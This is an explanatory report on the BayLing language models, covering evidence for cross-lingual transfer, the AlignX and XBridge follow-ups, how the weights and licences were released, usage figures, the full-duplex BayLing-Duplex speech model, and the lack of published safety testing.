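These results are much stronger evidence that reading ability transfers between languages than that knowledge does. The reading gains may be inflated, because Ranaldi and colleagues counted only exact matches, so a model could score higher just by learning to answer in the expected form. They also added examples without removing others, so the larger training set may explain some of the gain. Still, the benefit grew with the number of translations, and translating out of English helped more than translating into it.

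Li, Wang and colleagues at the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences, tested a stronger training method in *Improving In-context Learning of Multilingual Generative Language Models with Cross-lingual Alignment* (2023). They trained models to bring the internal states for a sentence and its translation closer together, and to answer a question in a different language from the one in which it was asked. LLaMA-7B's average score over five tests of understanding and reasoning, in English and Chinese, rose from 62.9 to 65.5. English rose by 2.9 points and Chinese by 2.2, though Chinese should have gained more if ability were passing from English to Chinese.

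A comparison with ordinary multilingual tuning is more favourable. A model tuned on many languages, with each request and its answer in the same language, improved on LLaMA in English but not in Chinese. Li and colleagues' method beat this model by 2.3 points in Chinese and 1.3 in English, so the cross-lingual part of the training probably helped Chinese somewhat. Bringing the internal states together did not help by itself.

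The best evidence that a link to English matters comes from Ravisankar and colleagues at the University of Maryland, although they did no translation training. They collected questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language. While the model processed the non-English version, they replaced its internal state at one layer with the state from the English version. For Italian questions from Belebele, doing this at a middle layer corrected 68.9% of the errors. Some corrections might have come only from copying the letter of the right answer, so the team also tried states from unrelated English questions with the same answer letter. For 41.2% of the errors, only the state from the matching question corrected the answer.

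In those cases the model could do the task, but failed to reach the necessary internal state from Italian input. This fits the BayLing group's account of what an English-centred model lacks, but doesn't show that translation training supplies it.

### The group's own second thoughts

Mengyu Bu, Yang Feng and colleagues at the institute and at Baidu returned to the problem in September 2025 with *AlignX*. They argue that training on translations changes a model's internal states only indirectly and often imprecisely, and they list both BayLing models among the methods that work this way. Their alternative adds an explicit penalty. For a sentence x and its translation y, training reduces

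−log [ exp(sim(hₓ, hᵧ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(hₓ, hⱼ)/τ) ],

where h is a sentence's average internal state at a middle layer, sim measures similarity, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over the translations in the same batch. The penalty is low when a sentence is closer to its own translation than to the others. A second penalty, at the last layer, keeps the languages distinguishable so that the model still answers in the right one. After this stage, the team tuned the model on a mixture of translations and general requests.

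The experiments include a control that used the same data without the two penalties, and a re-test of BayLing-2-8B. The figures below are averages over up to ten languages. FLORES-101 translation scores are in BLEU, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | FLORES-101 | TruthfulQA | HellaSwag | XNLI | XStoryCloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.32 | 34.22 | 42.18 | 40.40 | 69.30 |
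| BayLing-2-8B | 18.33 | 27.87 | 41.90 | 36.87 | 66.30 |
| Control without penalties | 20.94 | 34.34 | 42.86 | 41.07 | 69.69 |
| AlignX | 20.75 | 36.00 | 43.40 | 40.71 | 69.99 |

BayLing-2-8B falls below its base on all five. The control improves slightly on the same base, so Llama 3's strength cannot be the whole reason for BayLing 2's losses. With the older LLaMA-7B as the base, the control gained much more. Its score on XStoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story, rose from 58.75% to 62.95%, and the penalties added less than two points. Most of the improvement therefore came from the data, but the data included 10,000 general requests in each language, so the gain can't all be attributed to translation.

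The re-test results are more favorable to BayLing 1 than to its successor. BayLing-1-7B beat LLaMA-7B on all four general tests. On XStoryCloze in Chinese, it scored 62.5% against LLaMA-7B's 54.2%, and guessing would give 50%. The two models scored about the same in Hindi and Arabic. Because the questions have fixed answers, these results are firmer evidence than BayLing-80 that BayLing's Chinese improved outside translation.

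ParroT, another version of LLaMA-7B tuned to translate, shows that translation training does not always bring such an improvement. Its BLEU score for English-to-Chinese translation was 12.6, compared with LLaMA's 5.7, yet it scored only 53.7% on the Chinese stories. BayLing's interactive dialogues might explain the difference, but so might its larger training set or its ShareGPT conversations.

In March 2026 the group left the language model's parameters unchanged. In *Language on Demand, Knowledge at Core*, Bu and Feng (2026) placed a language model between the two halves of NLLB, Meta's translation model. The first half processes the question in any language NLLB supports, the language model works on it in English, and the second half writes the answer. Small connecting layers convert one model's internal states into a form the other can use. Bu and Feng keep the 2023 premise that the model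 has the knowledge but lacks access to it from other languages. They now warn that retraining a model on many languages can interfere with those it already handles well, as happened with BayLing-2-8B.

Bu and Feng tested XBridge on school mathematics problems in ten languages, using a language model specialised in mathematics. XBridge averaged 53.8%, compared with 37.3% for the same model after ordinary multilingual fine-tuning. It scored 48.4% against 30.0% in Bengali, and 67.2% against 48.0% in English. Bu and Feng trained the connecting layers on mathematics problems in all ten languages. But the language model itself stayed frozen, and using a smaller version of NLLB made the translations worse while hardly changing the mathematics scores, so the skill must have come mainly from the language model. This is the group's strongest evidence that ability acquired in English can serve other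 languages. Translation data also contributed, since performance dropped substantially when Bu and Feng skipped the stage that trains the connecting layers on translations.

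## How open was BayLing, and where does it stand among Chinese academic models?

Anyone can download and run BayLing, but nobody outside the group can repeat its training, because the group does not appear to have published the 160,000 translation dialogues. BayLing took far less training than the Chinese academic models that learned Chinese from large amounts of text. There is little sign that many people use it today. The institute still uses the name, and in June 2026 it released BayLing-Duplex, a speech model that has little in common with the original.

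### A download that needed LLaMA

Zhang and colleagues posted the 7B and 13B models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 15 June 2023 and released the paper on 21 June. On 6 July, they released version 1.1 of the 13B model, which had extra training on Chinese knowledge.

The June files contained only the differences, or delta, between BayLing's weights (its parameters) and LLaMA's. If training had moved a parameter from 0.130 to 0.127, the file would hold −0.003. The BayLing group released the weights this way because Meta gave out LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied for them, and only for non-commercial use. Posting a full model made from LLaMA would in effect have meant handing out LLaMA too. To use BayLing, one has to obtain LLaMA separately and run a script that adds the two sets of numbers together. The links that Zhang and colleagues give for Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-7B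 also lead to difference files.

Version 1.1 works without a separate copy of LLaMA, so the download must contain the complete parameters. The group does not explain why it changed its practice after three weeks, or say whether Meta had agreed. It recommends version 1.1 as the best BayLing model but published no test results for it. The scores in the repository come from the paper and are for version 1.0.

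### What the group published

Besides the weights, the group published the code for running the model, the BayLing-80 questions, and the WMT22 test set translations from every system in its comparison. It also posted the systems' answers to BayLing-80 with GPT-4's reviews of them. Other teams can use this material to score the old GPT-4 and Google translations with a newer measure, or to check whether BayLing's answer came first in every GPT-4 review.

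The repository's list of releases includes neither the training dialogues nor the training code. The Institute of Computing Technology has a newer Hugging Face account for the BayLing series, which held no public data sets in June 2026. The older account, ICTNLP, has a BayLing collection with four models and no data. The lack of dialogues is a serious obstacle to reproducing BayLing, because they were the new part of the method. The missing code matters less, since the paper gives the main settings and other tools can train a LLaMA model. The group has shared data for other projects, including a set of 200,000 examples in its collection for LLaMA-Omni, a speech model.

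### A free licence with restrictions behind it

Zhang and colleagues released the difference files and the inference code under version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv3), which allows commercial use but requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release the source under the same licence. The group described the online demo, however, as a research preview for non-commercial use only, subject to LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's terms for data generated by its models, ShareGPT's privacy practices and the WMT22 data licence.

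The two sets of terms are hard to reconcile. A difference file works only when combined with LLaMA, and the BayLing group could not waive Meta's ban on commercial use by releasing its own part under a free licence. OpenAI's and ShareGPT's conditions apply to the demo because of the model's training data, and the downloadable model was trained on the same data. A company that read only the GPLv3 notice in 2023 could easily have overestimated its rights. The notice also mentions only the "delta version" of the weights, so the terms for the complete version 1.1 are unclear.

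The group gave even less information with BayLing 2. The model descriptions for ICTNLP's *bayling-2-7b* and *bayling-2-llama-3-8b* each contain only one entry, the GPLv3 licence. Neither mentions Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3, which permit most commercial use but attach conditions.

### Two routes to a Chinese model

In 2023, Chinese academic teams could build a chat model in two main ways, by training one on a large amount of Chinese text or by adapting LLaMA.

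| Model | Developer | Parameters | How it learned Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | Tsinghua University | 6 billion | Large-scale training on Chinese and English text, then tuning |
| MOSS | Fudan University | 16 billion | Large-scale training that included Chinese text, then tuning |
| Chinese-Alpaca | Yiming Cui and colleagues | 7, 13 and 33 billion | LLaMA with a larger vocabulary and more training on Chinese text, then tuning |
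| BayLing 1 | Institute of Computing Technology | 7 and 13 billion | LLaMA with tuning only |

Chinese-Alpaca and BayLing both started from LLaMA but addressed its weakness in Chinese differently. *CLEVA* (2023), an evaluation of 23 models that can handle Chinese, explains that Cui's team, which built Chinese-Alpaca, extended LLaMA's vocabulary to represent Chinese better. The tokenizer then splits fewer Chinese characters into bytes, so more text fits into a conversation, but the model needs a good deal of Chinese text to learn the new tokens. Zhang and colleagues, who built BayLing, wanted to avoid that extra training and describe no change to the vocabulary.

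BayLing was therefore cheaper to build, and it roughly matched the smaller ChatGLM-6B in Chinese. With version 1.1, though, the group moved towards the other approach by training the model on more Chinese material.

### Who used it?

The other models in the table appear more often in later research. *CIF-Bench* (February 2024), a test of how well models follow Chinese instructions, included several Chinese-Alpaca models. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) used ChatGLM3-6B, a successor to ChatGLM-6B, as one of ten comparison models. BayLing appears in *AlignX*, but the BayLing group was involved in that paper, so it is poor evidence of wider use.

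In mid-2026, the four BayLing models in ICTNLP's collection had only 7 to 10 downloads each, a count that on Hugging Face normally covers the past month. The most popular, the 13B difference file, had 12 likes, compared with 418 for the group's LLaMA-Omni. The only entry on the discussion page for *bayling-13b-diff* is a bot's offer of the file in another format.

BayLing attracted more interest on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. According to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, an index of software projects, 315 users had starred the repository by June 2026 and 18 had made their own copies. Only four of those stars came in the last year, and the group had not updated the code since December 2024. These figures leave out anyone who got the models from Wisemodel, a Chinese site, or used the group's online demo, and recent downloads are weak evidence of how many people tried BayLing in the summer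 of 2023. The figures suggest that few people use it now, which is normal for a three-year-old model.

### BayLing-Duplex

*BayLing-Duplex* (Fang, Guo and Feng, 2026) describes the newest BayLing model, which is designed for spoken conversation. The model is full-duplex, meaning that it processes the user's speech even while it is speaking, and it controls when it starts and stops speaking. Most speech models take turns with the user and rely on a separate program, called a voice activity detector, to detect when the user has finished and then pass them the recording. Because the detector responds to sound and not to meaning, it can mistake a pause to think for the end of a question.

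They did this by turning the conversation into one long sequence of tokens. A speech tokenizer converts sound into 12.5 tokens per second. Each block of the sequence covers 0.8 seconds and contains ten tokens of the user's speech, five of text and ten of the model's speech. The model receives the user's tokens and predicts the other fifteen. The user never sees the text, which serves as a draft of what the model is about to say.

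Four special tokens in the text stream control the timing. One keeps the model silent and another starts a reply. The third shows that the model has finished writing its reply but is still speaking it, and the fourth marks the end of both text and speech. Fang and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks for the time. The text stream contains silence tokens until the question ends. The model then predicts the token that starts a reply and begins, "The time is". One second later the user interrupts to ask for Beijing time. The model falls silent and starts again with "9PM" a second and a half after the interruption. It makes all these decisions by predicting the next token, so it needs no detector or other extra component.

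The block length is a compromise. Shorter blocks would leave room for too little text and make the timing unsteady, while longer ones would make the model slow to respond. At the chosen length, the model takes at least 0.8 seconds to react.

### 400,000 samples on top of someone else's training

Fang and colleagues write that training a full-duplex model usually takes millions of hours of speech, plus tens of thousands of hours of two-sided dialogue, which most academic teams cannot afford. They instead tuned GLM-4-Voice, a turn-based speech model built on a 9-billion-parameter language model, on 400,000 samples. They needed less data because GLM-4-Voice's developers had already trained it on millions of hours of speech and text. BayLing 1 had relied on LLaMA in the same way. GLM-4-Voice belongs to the GLM family, as does ChatGLM-6B, BayLing's Chinese rival in 2023.

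The data is much better documented than BayLing 1's. Fang and colleagues began with 200,000 dialogues adapted from two public collections, which had been rewritten by Llama 3.3 70B and converted to speech with a synthesizer. They made one version in which the model answers 0.8 seconds after the user finishes, and another in which the user interrupts and the model stops 0.8 to 2 seconds later.

A difficulty was that most of the text stream consists of silence tokens, while the token that starts a reply occurs only once per turn. Training therefore reduced a weighted average of the errors,

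L = Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the error on token i and wᵢ its weight. With equal weights, the model learned to stay silent too often and answered within three seconds in only 60.3% of cases. Giving silence tokens a weight of 0.1, and the tokens that start and end replies a weight of 10, raised this to 88.9%.

In a short final stage, Fang and colleagues trained the model on pairs of dialogues with the same words but different timing, so that it would favor the version in which it reacted promptly over one in which it answered late or kept talking after an interruption. They then compared it with Moshi, a full-duplex model that the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024.

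| Measure | Moshi | BayLing-Duplex before the final stage | BayLing-Duplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts to reply within 3 seconds | 71.9% | 88.9% | 92.0% |
| Stops within 2 seconds of an interruption | 81.9% | 91.4% | 100.0% |
| Time taken to stop | 2.07 s | 1.51 s | 1.10 s |
| Quality of reply (GPT-4o's score, 1 to 5) | 2.17 | 3.23 | 3.39 |
| Correct answers, Llama Questions | 21.0% | 44.3% | 46.0% |
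| Correct answers, Web Questions | 9.2% | 18.0% | 18.1% |

The perfect score for interruptions is less impressive than it looks, because a model that stays silent also passes the test. The version with equal weights was often silent and scored 100% too. The finished model is clearly not passing most items through silence, since it usually replies on time and gives better answers than Moshi after an interruption. But the test's two-second limit is the longest delay in the model's training examples, which works in its favor. All the training and test audio was synthetic, with one clear voice and no background noise, so it is unknown how well the model would perform in a car or a busy room.

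Moshi's weaker answers may come more from its underlying language model than from how it handles turns. A turn-based version of GLM-4-Voice that Fang and colleagues tuned on the same data is a better comparison. It scored 45.3% on Llama Questions and 15.9% on Web Questions, while BayLing-Duplex scored 44.3% and 18.0% before its final stage. Learning to listen and speak at once therefore did little or no harm to BayLing-Duplex's answers.

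Fang and colleagues have published the model's weights and the code for running it, though users must download GLM-4-Voice's speech tokenizer and decoder separately. They intend the release for research only.

### No published safety test

In the repository, Zhang and colleagues warn that BayLing may produce harmful or biased content, and they accept no liability for misuse. They don't say how often this happens. The sample conversation about a child with poor marks shows a small example of bias. After the kind letter to the daughter, the user asks for a version for a son and then says that a son needs a tougher tone. The model complies. It also assumes the parent is a father, which the user never said, and he goes from "very sad" about the daughter's marks to "very dissatisfied" with the son's.

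The group could have tested the model's safety more systematically. Two months before BayLing came out, *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a public library of 100,000 test prompts, covering eight kinds of unsafe situation and six kinds of instruction attack. But the main evaluations of BayLing 1 and BayLing 2 include no safety benchmark. In the BayLing 2 paper, Zhang and colleagues write that taking most of the instructions from news sources ensures "data quality and security", but they report no test of whether this made the model's answers safer.

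Outside evaluations don't fill the gap. *CValues* (July 2023) reported human safety ratings for ten models, including ChatGLM-6B, MOSS and two versions of Chinese-Alpaca, but not BayLing, which was only a few weeks old. Its results don't show how safe BayLing was, because models built on LLaMA differed widely. Chinese-Alpaca-Plus-7B scored close to ChatGPT, its 13B version did worse, and Ziya-LLaMA-13B did poorly. The researchers thought that safety examples in the tuning data explained the good scores. BayLing's tuning data included ChatGPT conversations, which may have contained some refusals, but nobody appears to have measured their effect. The 2025 comparison with DeepSeek's models also left out BayLing.

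Fang and colleagues warn that BayLing-Duplex's natural, real-time speech could help people impersonate others and that, because the model always listens, it could record bystanders without their consent. They recommend that any commercial product check the speaker's identity, watermark its synthetic speech and get explicit consent to recording. The paper reports no test of how the model responds to harmful requests.

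Two BayLing papers name the Key Laboratory of AI Safety of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as an affiliation, but they are about multilingual ability and the timing of speech, not safety. The BayLing 2 paper lists Yang Feng there, and the BayLing-Duplex paper lists all three of its authors. The 2023 paper doesn't mention the laboratory. The Chinese word 安全 (ānquán) means both "safety" and "security", and Bi, a doctoral student at the institute who belongs to the laboratory and studies trustworthy language models, calls it the Key Laboratory of AI Security. Some researchers at the institute do work on safety and security. VIPL's *AI Safety and Trustworthiness Group*, for example, develops ways to evaluate the security of AI algorithms.
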